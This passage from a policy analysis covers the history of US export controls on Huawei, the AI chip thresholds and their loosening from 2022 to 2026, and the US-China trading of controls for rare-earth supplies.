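BIS softened the listing within days. Many rural American phone companies used Huawei equipment and needed updates and spare parts, so BIS issued a temporary general license, which any exporter could use without applying. It covered support for existing networks and phones, research on security flaws, and work on international 5G standards. BIS extended it five times, by six weeks to three months each time, and let it expire on 13 August 2020.

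The license never allowed American companies to supply parts for new Huawei products, although its repeated extensions looked like retreats. The 25% allowance for American content in foreign-made products was a bigger gap in the controls. By June 2019, American companies were using it to supply Huawei legally from their foreign factories and subsidiaries.

### The Osaka offer

Xi raised Huawei in another call on 18 June 2019. Trump told him that the company could be part of the trade deal, according to a passage of Bolton's memoir quoted by theBreaker.news. Eleven days later, at a summit in Osaka, Trump announced that American companies could sell equipment to Huawei if the equipment posed "no great national security problem". Bolton also alleged that Trump had offered to drop the criminal prosecution of Huawei (Fortune, 2020).

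The offer helped bring Chinese negotiators back to the table, but it angered many Republicans. Rubio warned that Congress would restore the limits by law with a veto-proof majority. In tweets reproduced by Converge Digest, he said a reversal would "destroy the credibility" of the administration's warnings about the company. White House economic adviser Larry Kudlow said the next day that the offer was "not a general amnesty".

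Ross decided in July that Huawei would stay on the list and license applications would still face a presumption of denial, but that Commerce would approve sales that did not threaten national security. The department issued the first such licenses in November, including one for Microsoft to sell mass-market software. Trump's promise to Xi therefore led to licenses for particular sales but did not remove Huawei from the list.

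Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, had said weeks earlier that the listing would cost the company $30 billion in revenue. He now said Trump's offer would have little effect. According to Fortune (2019), press reports that week suggested Trump's reversals had mainly convinced China to end its dependence on American technology. Those reports came too soon to be good evidence, but Huawei had little reason to trust an offer that depended on trade talks.

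### The conditions Congress set

Members of both parties feared that Trump would trade Huawei away as he had ZTE, and this time Congress passed a limit. The defense authorization act that Trump signed on 20 December 2019 barred the Commerce Secretary from removing Huawei from the Entity List without first certifying to congressional committees that:

- Huawei had resolved the charges that led to its listing;
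- it had resolved any other charges of violating US sanctions;
- regulations sufficiently restricted trade in items that would threaten American telecommunications networks;
- Commerce had reduced other threats from Huawei as far as possible.

The original proposal, by Representative Mike Gallagher, would have required a certificate that neither Huawei nor its senior officers had violated US or UN sanctions over a five-year period (Gallagher, in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 116–19*). Huawei could not have met this factual test by paying a fine. Under the final version, a settlement like ZTE's might have satisfied the first two conditions, and the other two relied largely on the Secretary's judgment. Congress did not give itself a vote on the certificate. The law firm Orrick's *New Syria North Korea and Other Sanctions Provisions Enacted* (2019) said only that the act "purports to restrict"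 the administration's discretion.

The act also placed no limits on licenses and required only an annual report on them. A president could therefore help Huawei by approving its suppliers' license applications while leaving it on the list.

### Extending the rules to foreign factories

Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed many of the chips in Huawei's products, and foreign manufacturers, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, made them. The 2019 listing generally did not stop this trade, because the chips were made outside the United States to a Chinese design.

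In May 2020 BIS amended the foreign direct product rule so that foreign factories using American equipment needed a license to make chips to Huawei's designs. Ross said that Huawei had "stepped-up efforts" to replace American products with its own, but that those efforts still depended on American technology. Huawei could still buy finished chips designed by other companies until August, when BIS began requiring a license for foreign-made chips developed or produced with American software or technology whenever Huawei was involved in the sale. This put them under the same restrictions as comparable American chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology*.

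The two governments had signed a first trade deal that January, so the administration may have felt freer to tighten the rules. The strictest controls on Huawei came 15 months after the listing, which gave the company time to stock up on chips and look for other suppliers.

### Licenses under Trump and Biden

The August rule had exceptions too. By October 2020 Commerce officials were telling chip companies that they would grant licenses for products that did not support 5G, and Intel had already received some licenses.

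President Biden inherited both the listing and the licenses. In February 2021 a fact sheet from the House Foreign Affairs Committee urged the Senate not to vote on his nominee for Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, until she promised to keep Huawei on the list. The Senate confirmed her, and Huawei stayed on the list. Commerce also kept approving sales, with licenses worth tens of billions of dollars granted between November 2020 and April 2021, under both administrations. Companies often sell less than a license allows, so actual sales may have been lower.

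In 2024 Huawei launched a laptop with a new Intel processor, and Republicans in Congress attacked the Biden administration for allowing it. Commerce then revoked some of the remaining licenses, including ones held by Intel and Qualcomm, which required no new rule.

American companies thus had very different access to Huawei in 2019, 2021 and 2024, though it remained on the Entity List throughout. The list alone does not show most of the changes in how strict the control was.

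### What Huawei did under the controls

By December 2019 Huawei was making smartphones without American chips, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Mulligan and Linebaugh. It also developed its own operating system because the listing had cut its new phones off from Google's apps.

The 2020 rules did much more damage because they cut Huawei off from TSMC. Huawei sold its budget phone brand, Honor, later that year, and its revenue fell steeply in 2021. In 2023 it released a phone with an advanced processor made in China by SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker. Many people in Washington had thought the controls would prevent this.

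Huawei could again make a competitive phone, but its chips were several years behind the leading ones. SMIC's manufacturing process was less advanced than the one TSMC had used for Huawei's best phone chip in 2020.

By 2024 Huawei's revenue was close to its 2020 peak. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes the company as having "roared back, arguably stronger", through its own inventions, new products and software that competes with Google's and Apple's. That is fair about its independence from American suppliers but too generous about its size, since Huawei had been growing quickly before the controls and then took about four years to return to roughly the same revenue. The controls hurt Huawei but did not put it out of business, and they gave it a strong reason to build up Chinese suppliers. It has since become China's leading designer of AI chips.

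### Why Huawei's listing outlasted ZTE's ban

| | ZTE | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Legal tool | Denial order | Entity List, with wider foreign direct product rules from 2020 |
| Stated reason | False statements about disciplining staff | Alleged sanctions violations and a wider security risk |
| Role in trade talks | Released after Xi's request | Relief offered at Osaka, followed by some licenses |
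| Limit set by Congress | None, after negotiators dropped the Senate's ban | Four conditions for removal from the list |
| Time in force | 89 days | More than five years by the end of 2024 |

The order against ZTE punished a specific breach, so Commerce could replace it with another punishment and present the change as a tough settlement rather than a concession. Huawei's listing also began with alleged sanctions violations, but the administration had justified it to the public mainly as protection against a security threat, which a fine could not remove.

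Hostility in Congress explains less of the difference. The House Intelligence Committee had warned about both companies in 2012, and the 2018 defense act barred both from federal purchasing. But the executive branch treated Huawei as the greater danger and was urging allies to keep it out of their 5G networks. Lifting the restrictions on Huawei would have undercut that campaign.

Trump was willing to bargain over both companies. ZTE was close to collapse, which gave Xi an urgent reason to ask for help and made relief a valuable concession. Huawei could survive for a while without relief. A control that threatens to destroy a company may be more likely to end up in a trade deal than one that only weakens it, though two cases are thin evidence.

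It is hard to say how much the 2019 act helped keep Huawei on the list, because no president has tried to remove the company and Trump had chosen to leave it there five months before he signed the act. The act made a sudden release like ZTE's more difficult, because the Secretary would have had to certify in writing that Huawei no longer posed the same threat. The ZTE affair probably had a larger effect, because it led lawmakers of both parties to watch for a similar deal over Huawei and to threaten legislation as soon as Trump proposed one.

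## AI chips: tightening from 2022, loosening from 2025

In 2020, as part of its campaign against Huawei, Washington used the foreign direct product rule to control chips made abroad, stopping TSMC from making Huawei's chips in Taiwan. A few analysts saw that the same rule could keep advanced AI chips from everyone in China. "We realized we had a chokepoint," Chris McGuire, who was then leading research at a congressional commission on AI, told The Wire China, a magazine on Chinese business. He and several like-minded researchers joined the Biden administration in 2021 and helped turn the idea into policy.

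### Two aims

For years the United States had tried to keep China a fixed distance behind, an approach known as a sliding scale. Companies could sell technology a couple of generations old, and officials raised the limits as the newest products improved, much as presidents did with computers from 1999 to 2002.

On 16 September 2022 the Biden administration publicly dropped the policy of staying only a couple of generations ahead. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said that in advanced logic and memory chips "we must maintain as large of a lead as ...". *Back to the Future*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China, calls this approach "freeze-in-place". The limit stays fixed while American chips improve, so the gap grows.

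The two aims call for opposite responses when China learns to make a chip as good as the limit allows. Under a sliding scale, the United States has reason to raise the limit, because American companies are losing sales for little benefit, while under the freeze it has reason to look harder at how China makes its chips. A sliding limit has to loosen from time to time to work as intended, so officials can disagree about whether a change is routine upkeep or a reversal.

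### The first rule

President Biden approved the plan by early 2022 and urged his staff to "use a scalpel". Officials hoped that Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, would join in, but the talks went slowly. Meanwhile Nvidia was about to start full production of its most powerful chip, the H100, and they wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. In August, as China held military exercises around Taiwan, officials told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H100 or its predecessor, the A100, to China.

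The public rule followed on 7 October and covered AI chips, computers containing them, and chipmaking equipment. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security justified the rule on the grounds that China could use the chips to develop weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons, and surveillance systems.

Companies complained that the rule was too complex and came with too little warning. One member of Congress passed on a constituent's prediction that foreign chips, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap. BIS answered requests for more time by saying that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile. The three big American equipment makers, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, argued that they would lose ground to foreign rivals, and persuaded many officials that narrow controls on equipment would be enough. Japan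 and the Netherlands agreed in January 2023 to restrict their own equipment makers.

Nvidia lobbied less successfully. "They wanted no line to be drawn," a former Commerce official told The Wire China, adding that the company might have done better by arguing over where to draw it.

### Total processing performance

The line depends mainly on total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out the formula:

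TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that a chip can perform each second. Chipmakers count each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed on the chip's datasheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip is multiplying. Multiplying by it puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. A chip that does 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that does 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its highest score counts.

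The 2022 limit was a TPP of 4,800. Nvidia rates the A100, released in 2020, at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, or 4% over the limit. The H100 does about 990 trillion, which gives a TPP of about 15,840, more than three times the limit.

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips above a set speed. Developers train large models on thousands of linked chips, so slow links should have made a chip much less useful to them. Nvidia slowed the links on its chips and legally sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800.

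### The 2023 revision and the H20

BIS decided that the new chips offered "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models, and in October 2023 it dropped the test of link speed. It also seems to have wanted to stop Chinese companies from making up for weaker chips by buying more of them, which meant lowering the TPP limit to 1,600. According to CSET, a Georgetown University research center whose alumni had helped design the controls, a limit of 1,600 on its own would also have caught gaming cards and discontinued data-center chips, which the government did not want to control.

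BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the processor's area in square millimeters. A high density is a sign of modern design and manufacturing. Under the revised rule, exporters need a full license for a data-center chip if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. Below those limits, they need only a faster form of approval for chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

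Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, around these numbers. CompareAll's specification listing, *NVIDIA GeForce H20 (96GB)*, gives its speed as 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second.

| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations a second | TPP | Requirement under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | Full license |
| H100 | about 990 | about 15,840 | Full license |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | None |

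The H20's TPP was 32 points below 2,400. Nvidia built it on the same large piece of silicon as the H100, about 814 square millimeters, but disabled much of the computing power, so its performance density was only about 2.9. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line".

The H20 was between 3.3 and 6.69 times slower than the H100 in AI work, according to Tom's Hardware. The larger figure matches the ratio of their TPPs. But TPP, like the MTOPS formula of the 1990s, leaves out how fast a chip can read its memory, and Nvidia had given the H20 fast memory. Memory speed matters most for inference, the running of a model after it has been trained. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in *The H20 Problem* that the H20 was 20% faster than the H100 at inference and urged BIS to block it.

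The 2023 revision also extended the license requirement to 43 more countries and to Chinese companies' subsidiaries worldwide, to make it harder to get the chips through a third country. According to The Wire China, the Commerce Department, under Secretary Gina Raimondo, had proposed a softer limit that would have let Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, but the White House and the three other departments involved overruled it.

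Nvidia's sales in China almost tripled in dollars between 2022 and 2024, though their share of its revenue fell from 21% to 13%.

### Memory and the AI Diffusion Rule

In December 2024 BIS restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to an AI processor, if it exceeds 2 gigabytes a second per square millimeter. The same package added controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and put 140 organizations on the Entity List, according to Caixin's *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025). The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) reports that Japan and the Netherlands got exemptions from the equipment rules in exchange for tightening their own.

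Memory soon became a bottleneck for Huawei. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could make up to 1.5 million processor dies in 2025 but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished AI chips, because it lacked memory. Rhodium Group notes that slow rulemaking had let China stockpile, so the control might have done more if it had come earlier. Raimondo, whose department wrote the rule, said that month that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand."

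BIS also responded to the discovery that TSMC had unknowingly made processors for Huawei, which other Chinese companies had ordered on Huawei's behalf. In January 2025 it told chip factories to presume that any advanced processor was a controlled AI chip. A factory could overcome the presumption if, for example, an approved designer vouched for the chip or the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors.

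The Biden administration's broadest step, also that January, was the AI Diffusion Rule. Officials feared that China was getting chips through countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, so the rule required licenses for advanced chips almost everywhere and limited how many most countries could buy. It exempted only 18 close allies, according to *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* from ITIF, a think tank that favors more chip sales.

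Michael Horowitz, who worked on the rule at the Defense Department, told The Wire China that having more American chips abroad makes it more likely that some will reach China, but that tight limits leave markets Chinese companies could fill. Nvidia publicly attacked the rule as a "200+ page regulatory morass, drafted in secret".

President Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, took a similar view. He agreed that smuggling had to be stopped, but not by sacrificing legitimate sales to the rest of the world, and in May 2025 he posted that the rule "must go". Five days later, the Commerce Department promised not to enforce it. No one had yet been required to comply with its main requirements.

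### The H20, April to August 2025

The second Trump administration began by tightening controls on China itself. On 9 April 2025 BIS wrote to Nvidia requiring a license to export the H20 there. BIS can impose such a requirement on a single company by letter, and by July it had issued no public rule on the H20. Nvidia told investors that officials had cited the risk of the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. The company wrote off billions of dollars in H20 inventory and purchase commitments.

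On 10 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump at the White House. Four days later the company said officials had assured it of licenses. The announcement came 96 days after the letter, about as long as the ban on ZTE had lasted.

Officials explained the reversal in several ways. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the aim was to "get Chinese developers addicted to the American AI stack", meaning American chips and the software that runs on them. He also suggested that the reversal was a concession in return for Chinese rare-earth magnets, although the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had told the Senate that there was no such exchange. Other officials said the April ban had been a bargaining tool all along, but Rhodium Group points out that they had never said so before. At a news conference on 11 August, Trump called the H20 "obsolete", which two analysts thought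 echoed Nvidia's private lobbying.

By then Nvidia and its rival AMD had agreed to the administration's condition that they give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. This was an odd condition for a security control, since the payment does nothing to make a chip safer. Officials had not written the arrangement into any rule by late August, when Nvidia's finance chief said some licenses had already come through, so the company could ship some chips without paying.

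Liza Tobin, who had worked on China at the National Security Council under Trump and Biden, said that the United States had "handed China the key" to its biggest constraint in AI. An unnamed Trump official replied, correctly, that the administration had still put a license requirement on a chip that Biden had left uncontrolled, though Biden officials said they would eventually have banned it.

Fewer people now had a say in the controls. When Commerce wanted a looser limit in 2023, three departments and the White House could stop it. By the end of summer 2025, the administration had closed the National Security Council office that had coordinated the controls, and BIS had lost at least 30% of the staff who worked on export policy and licenses. A former State Department official said a few people in the White House and Commerce, particularly Lutnick and Sacks, now made the decisions. Huang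 could also appeal to the President directly.

### The H200 for 25%

In August Trump suggested that he might allow sales of a chip from Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation, with 30% to 50% of its performance removed. Saif Khan, who helped design the Biden controls, said that unlimited sales of such a chip would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy". In November Trump decided against Blackwell sales.

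On 8 December he allowed the H200 instead, in return for 25% of the sales. The H200, from the previous generation, Hopper, has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory. Its TPP of 15,840 is 6.7 times that of the H20. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), a technical study, estimated that the proposed change could cut the performance gap created by the controls from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

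The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) puts the H200 at almost ten times the legal threshold. The threshold it uses is a total processing performance (TPP) of 1,600, but the H20 exceeded that and was still legal to export because of its low performance density. Comparing the H200 with the H20 is a better guide to how much changed.

The rule BIS published on 15 January 2026 limited case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X falls just under the TPP limit, so officials seem to have set it to fit a particular product, as they did with Itanium servers in 2002. The rule also covers less advanced chips already on sale in the United States, so the H100, which officials had hurried to keep out of China in 2022, became eligible for a license a little over three years later.

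To get the more favorable review, BIS requires a company to certify that:

- its total exports of the chip to China, measured in TPP, will not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers since the chip's launch;
- the sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from American buyers;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test samples from every shipment;
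- the chips are not for military or weapons use, and the buyer will screen anyone who uses them remotely.

The company also has to list the intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept the presumption of denial for sales to Chinese companies' operations in other countries. Jeffrey Kessler gave the official reason for the change in BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), saying that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

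### How the government collects the money

The testing requirement also lets the US government collect the 25% import tariff that Trump imposed on 14 January. TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, and without the requirement Nvidia could have shipped them straight to China. Because the laboratory has to be in the United States, the chips must first pass through American customs.

According to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), the tariff applies only to two narrow bands of chips, one of which includes the H200. It exempts chips for American data centers, research, startups, repairs, consumer products and government use, so it applies to little besides chips for export.

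The administration probably chose an import tariff because a direct charge looked illegal. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees "in connection with" license applications. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), it is debatable whether the tariff avoids these bans. A court could decide that it is in effect an export tax or a license fee. The tariff also relies on a law that lets the President adjust imports that threaten national security, but these chips enter the country only because BIS requires it. The administration's defenders can answer that the tariff might fall on some chips that stay in the United States, and that a company could avoid it by making the chips there.

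A court may never have to decide, because Nvidia and AMD have little reason to sue. If they won, the government could respond by refusing their licenses. Two Nvidia shareholders went to court in January 2026 but asked only to see company records.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee held a hearing on the day Trump imposed the tariff, and most members and witnesses were skeptical of the sales. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told the committee that "Congress needs to step in". Several bills on the subject were already pending.

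### The arguments over selling

The administration mainly argues that chip sales keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia. These developers write their software for Nvidia's chips, and if they can keep buying those chips they have less reason to switch to Huawei's. Huawei then loses customers and the money to improve. ITIF adds that sales in China help pay for American research, which matters in an industry with very high fixed costs. It proposes banning sales to organizations that threaten national security and letting everyone else in China buy each new chip after a wait, such as 6 or 12 months. It also criticizes the Trump administration for taking a cut of the revenue and for changing policy so often that companies cannot plan.

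The dependence argument assumes that an Nvidia chip sold in China replaces a Huawei chip. The Institute for Progress argues that China cannot make nearly enough chips, so its companies would buy both. It estimates Chinese output of AI chips at 1% to 4% of American output in 2025. Beijing can also guarantee Huawei's sales by telling companies to buy Chinese chips, and it has discouraged them from buying American ones.

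Rhodium Group also objects that a sliding scale rewards China for improving its own chips, since each improvement gives Washington a reason to allow exports of better ones. It expects Chinese companies to keep investing in Huawei in case the United States cuts them off again. The second point is probably the most serious weakness in the administration's case, because companies are slow to depend on a supplier they don't trust, and Washington had just banned and then released the H20 within about three months.

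Sacks has also argued that the Biden rules underestimated how many chips China could make. How well Chinese chips compare in quality depends on which American chip is for sale. Huawei's best chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, had a TPP of 12,032, according to *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*. That is five times the H20's, so refusing to sell the H20 denied China little that Huawei could not match in quality. But the 910C's TPP is only about three-quarters of the H200's, and Huawei did not plan to match the H200 until late 2027.

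Huawei's output is also small. McGuire calculates that even if Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest estimate he considers realistic, it would have produced about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia. Lutnick had told lawmakers that China would make only about 200,000. McGuire worked on the Biden controls and has a stake in their success, but the gap is so wide that his conclusion would hold even if the production figures were far off.

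Defenders of the sales also argue that the H200 is no longer the best chip. Nvidia released it in March 2024, and Trump excluded the newer Blackwells from the sales. But in December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200. The Institute for Progress estimates that a training system built from H200s would cost a Chinese company about 50% more than an equally powerful one built from Blackwells. The extra cost would rise if American developers learned to train models with 4-bit arithmetic, which Blackwells can do and Hoppers can't.

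The critics' largest estimates of the damage came before BIS announced its cap. The Institute for Progress calculated that without exports or smuggling the United States would acquire 21 to 49 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026, but that unlimited H200 sales could cut the ratio to between 1.2 and 6.7. McGuire assumed exports of three million H200s in 2026.

The cap makes three million very unlikely. By McGuire's own figures, Nvidia made at most 2.5 million AI chips in 2024 and five million in 2025, and about a fifth of the 2025 chips were Hoppers, so it made no more than 3.5 million Hoppers in the two years. Even if all of them had been H200s sold in the United States, Nvidia could have sent China only 1.75 million at the start of 2026. The real allowance must have been much lower, but it would still have added a lot to what China could make, and it grows with every H200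 that Nvidia sells in the United States.

The two sides also disagree about whether civilian sales help the Chinese military. Nvidia compares its chips to commercial jetliners and pickup trucks. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says private Chinese companies are using the chips to strengthen China's military. BIS tries to separate civilian from military use by setting conditions on buyers, but exporters have to rely largely on what buyers tell them. Checking how a buyer used an exported computer was already hard in the 1990s, and remote access makes it harder.

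Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's AI plan, told The Wire China that the controls were really about economic competition rather than China's military, which would use AI whether or not the H20 was on sale. If he is right, conditions on military buyers matter much less than the total number of chips that the United States lets China buy.

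## Controls traded for rare earths, 2025 to 2026

When President Xi asked the United States to lift its export ban on ZTE in 2018, he could offer trade talks and approval of a stalled merger in return. By 2025 China also had export controls on rare earths that could stop factories in the United States and Europe. Over seven months, the United States and China imposed new controls on each other, then withdrew or suspended most of them in trade deals.

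### What rare earths are for

Rare earths are 17 metals with very similar chemistry. Their most important use is in powerful magnets for electric vehicles, wind turbines and missiles. Magnet makers add small amounts of dysprosium or terbium to keep the magnets strong when hot. Aircraft engines need yttrium for a heat-resistant coating, and chipmakers use scandium.

Many countries have rare-earth ore, but the metals are so similar that separating them is difficult, and China dominates that step. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) puts China's share of refining at more than 90%. The International Energy Agency warned that China's controls could put $6.5 trillion of annual production at risk, according to ANI's *US Presses China on Rare Earths Ahead of Trump-Xi Meeting* (2026). That figure covers goods further down the supply chain, so it better indicates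 how much output depends on these metals than how much would be lost.

China had already responded to American chip controls by restricting exports of other metals. In December 2024, a day after the Biden administration restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, China banned most exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Chipmakers and weapons makers use all three.

### Licenses, magnets and design software

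In April 2025 China began requiring a license for each export of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium. China imposed the rule in retaliation for President Trump's "Liberation Day" tariffs, according to a Reuters report in Aaj TV's *White House gets small rare earth win* (2026). The rule applied to buyers everywhere, and the resulting shortages threatened factory production in both Europe and the United States, according to Ganglani's *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (2026).

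The two governments agreed in Geneva in May to cut tariffs, but American officials soon complained that China was still holding up magnet shipments. Late that month BIS told the main suppliers of chip-design software, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, that they needed licenses to sell it in China, where designers of advanced chips had few good substitutes. Negotiators agreed in London in June on a way to restore magnet shipments, and BIS withdrew the software limits in early July, about six weeks after imposing them. Because BIS had imposed the limits by letter, as it had the H20 restriction, it could lift them without amending any regulation.

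Later in July the administration promised Nvidia licenses for the H20. Commerce Secretary Lutnick tied that decision to the magnet deal too, though Treasury Secretary Bessent had denied any such link. Lutnick ran the department that grants the licenses, so his account deserves some weight. But Nvidia had lobbied hard for the sales, and the magnets may only have made an already attractive decision easier. The two governments published no text that would settle the question.

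### The affiliates rule and the Busan truce

On 30 September 2025 BIS published a rule, called the 50% Affiliates Rule in DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026), that extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Until then a listed company could often keep buying American goods through a subsidiary that BIS had not named. BIS had listed Huawei's subsidiaries one by one, but the new rule covered subsidiaries automatically, including ones that a listed company set up later.

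Nine days later China announced its broadest rare-earth controls so far. They added five elements, as well as processing equipment, some battery and graphite materials, and certain industrial diamonds. For the first time they also covered goods that foreign factories make with Chinese rare earths, in effect China's own version of the foreign direct product rule. The timing suggests a reply to the affiliates rule, though officials had probably been preparing such complicated measures for longer than nine days.

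Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to suspend both sets of rules for a year. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), the United States also cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points and paused measures against Chinese shipbuilding. China promised to buy soybeans, act against fentanyl ingredients and end its investigations of American chip companies. The affiliates rule was the only American export control in the published terms, which did not include the performance thresholds for AI chips or the restrictions on chipmaking equipment and memory.

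| Control | Date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US limits on AI chips for China | October 2022, revised 2023 | In force, with easier licensing for some chips since January 2026 |
| China's licenses for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| US license requirement for the H20 | April 2025 | In force, but Commerce has granted licenses since the summer of 2025 |
| US limits on chip-design software | May 2025 | BIS withdrew them in July 2025 |
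| US affiliates rule | September 2025 | BIS has suspended it until 10 January 2027 |
| China's wider rare-earth rules | October 2025 | China has suspended them until 10 January 2027 |

At Busan, both governments gave up their newest measures and kept the older ones that mattered more to them. BIS suspended the affiliates rule after about six weeks in force but did not repeal it, so the rule will return automatically when the suspension ends unless BIS acts again.

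### Slow deliveries

China kept its April 2025 licensing system in place after the Busan deal, although the White House had said China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on critical minerals through general licenses for American users and their suppliers. By May 2026 Chinese officials were granting licenses for cars and consumer electronics, but companies whose products might have military uses still faced delays.

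The dispute could affect AI directly through indium, which is not a rare earth but has been under Chinese export controls since February 2025. Manufacturers use an indium compound to make chips that carry data as light, including in AI data centers. In the 14 months after the controls began, China's indium exports fell by 77% to the United States and by about two-thirds worldwide, compared with the same period a year earlier. Aaj TV also reports that Coherent, the American company with 40% of the market for optical components made from the compound, sent its chief executive to Beijing with Trump that month.

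After that summit, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) said only that China would "address U.S. concerns" about shortages. China's Commerce Ministry left rare earths out of its own summary. In July the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, told the Senate that the United States was still not getting enough critical minerals from China, according to Seth's *US not getting enough critical minerals from China, Greer warns Senate* (2026).

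### What the 2026 summits left out

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. In Beijing in May they set up a Board of Trade for "non-sensitive goods", a category that excludes advanced chips. The chief executives of Nvidia and the memory maker Micron travelled with Trump, but the White House's list of results did not mention chip controls. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) judged that China wanted to extend the truce and avoid new American tariffs and export controls.

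At the Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi agreed to open a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also extended the Busan truce, but only by two months. The extension appeared to postpone the main disputes over tariffs, rare earths and technology restrictions to the next round of talks, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026).

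The original suspensions were due to end in the second week of November. On 5 November BIS filed a notice that extended the suspension of the affiliates rule until 10 January 2027. The next day Bessent and Greer told the Chinese Vice Premier, He Lifeng, that China must immediately deliver the minerals it had promised, according to AsiaOne's *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026). The warning carried no immediate penalty because BIS had already filed its extension. China announced a matching extension on 9 November.

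A week later the Commerce Department tightened its rules on AI chips and remote access, effective 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Their hour-long meeting was friendly but left the dispute over AI chips unresolved, Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). A consultant in Shenzhen told her that the two sides might prefer to start with farm trade, which was easier to settle than AI or semiconductors. Greer said the next day that there was no agreement to extend the truce past 10 January, and that China first had to ship more rare earths, and faster (EconoTimes, *Greer says rare-earth shipments must rise for China pact extension*, 2026).

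### Whether the core chip rules were for sale

Neither government has published a deal in which the United States gave up its performance thresholds for AI chips. The H20 decision came closest, if Lutnick's account is right, but the restriction on that chip was only three months old when the administration promised licenses, and it mainly closed a gap left by the 2023 thresholds.

The H200 decision is harder to classify. Trump allowed the sales less than six weeks after Busan, loosening a restriction from 2022. But the published price was a payment to the US government, with no accompanying Chinese promise on rare earths. Law professors Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, offer another explanation for such reversals. Federal money paid for 65% of American research and development in 1960 but only 19% in 2024, so companies such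 as Nvidia have less reason to fear offending the government. These companies have also come to rely on sales to China, which gives them more reason to fight the controls.

Lobbying explains the H20 and H200 decisions well, but it is a weaker explanation for the end of the software limits and the suspension of the affiliates rule, because both coincided with Chinese concessions on rare earths. Lobbying and bargaining over rare earths can also work together, since a president who wants to please Nvidia may find it easier to do so during a truce with China.

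China's response to the November 2026 chip rule is further evidence that the truce did not cover the core controls. Its Commerce Ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction". But eight days after the announcement, the ministry extended its suspension of the 2024 ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports until 27 January, according to *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. A ban on supplying the US military stayed in force. If China had thought that the Busan truce protected it from new chip rules, it would have had a reason to end the suspension. However, it may have extended the suspension because it valued the truce more than it disliked the rule.

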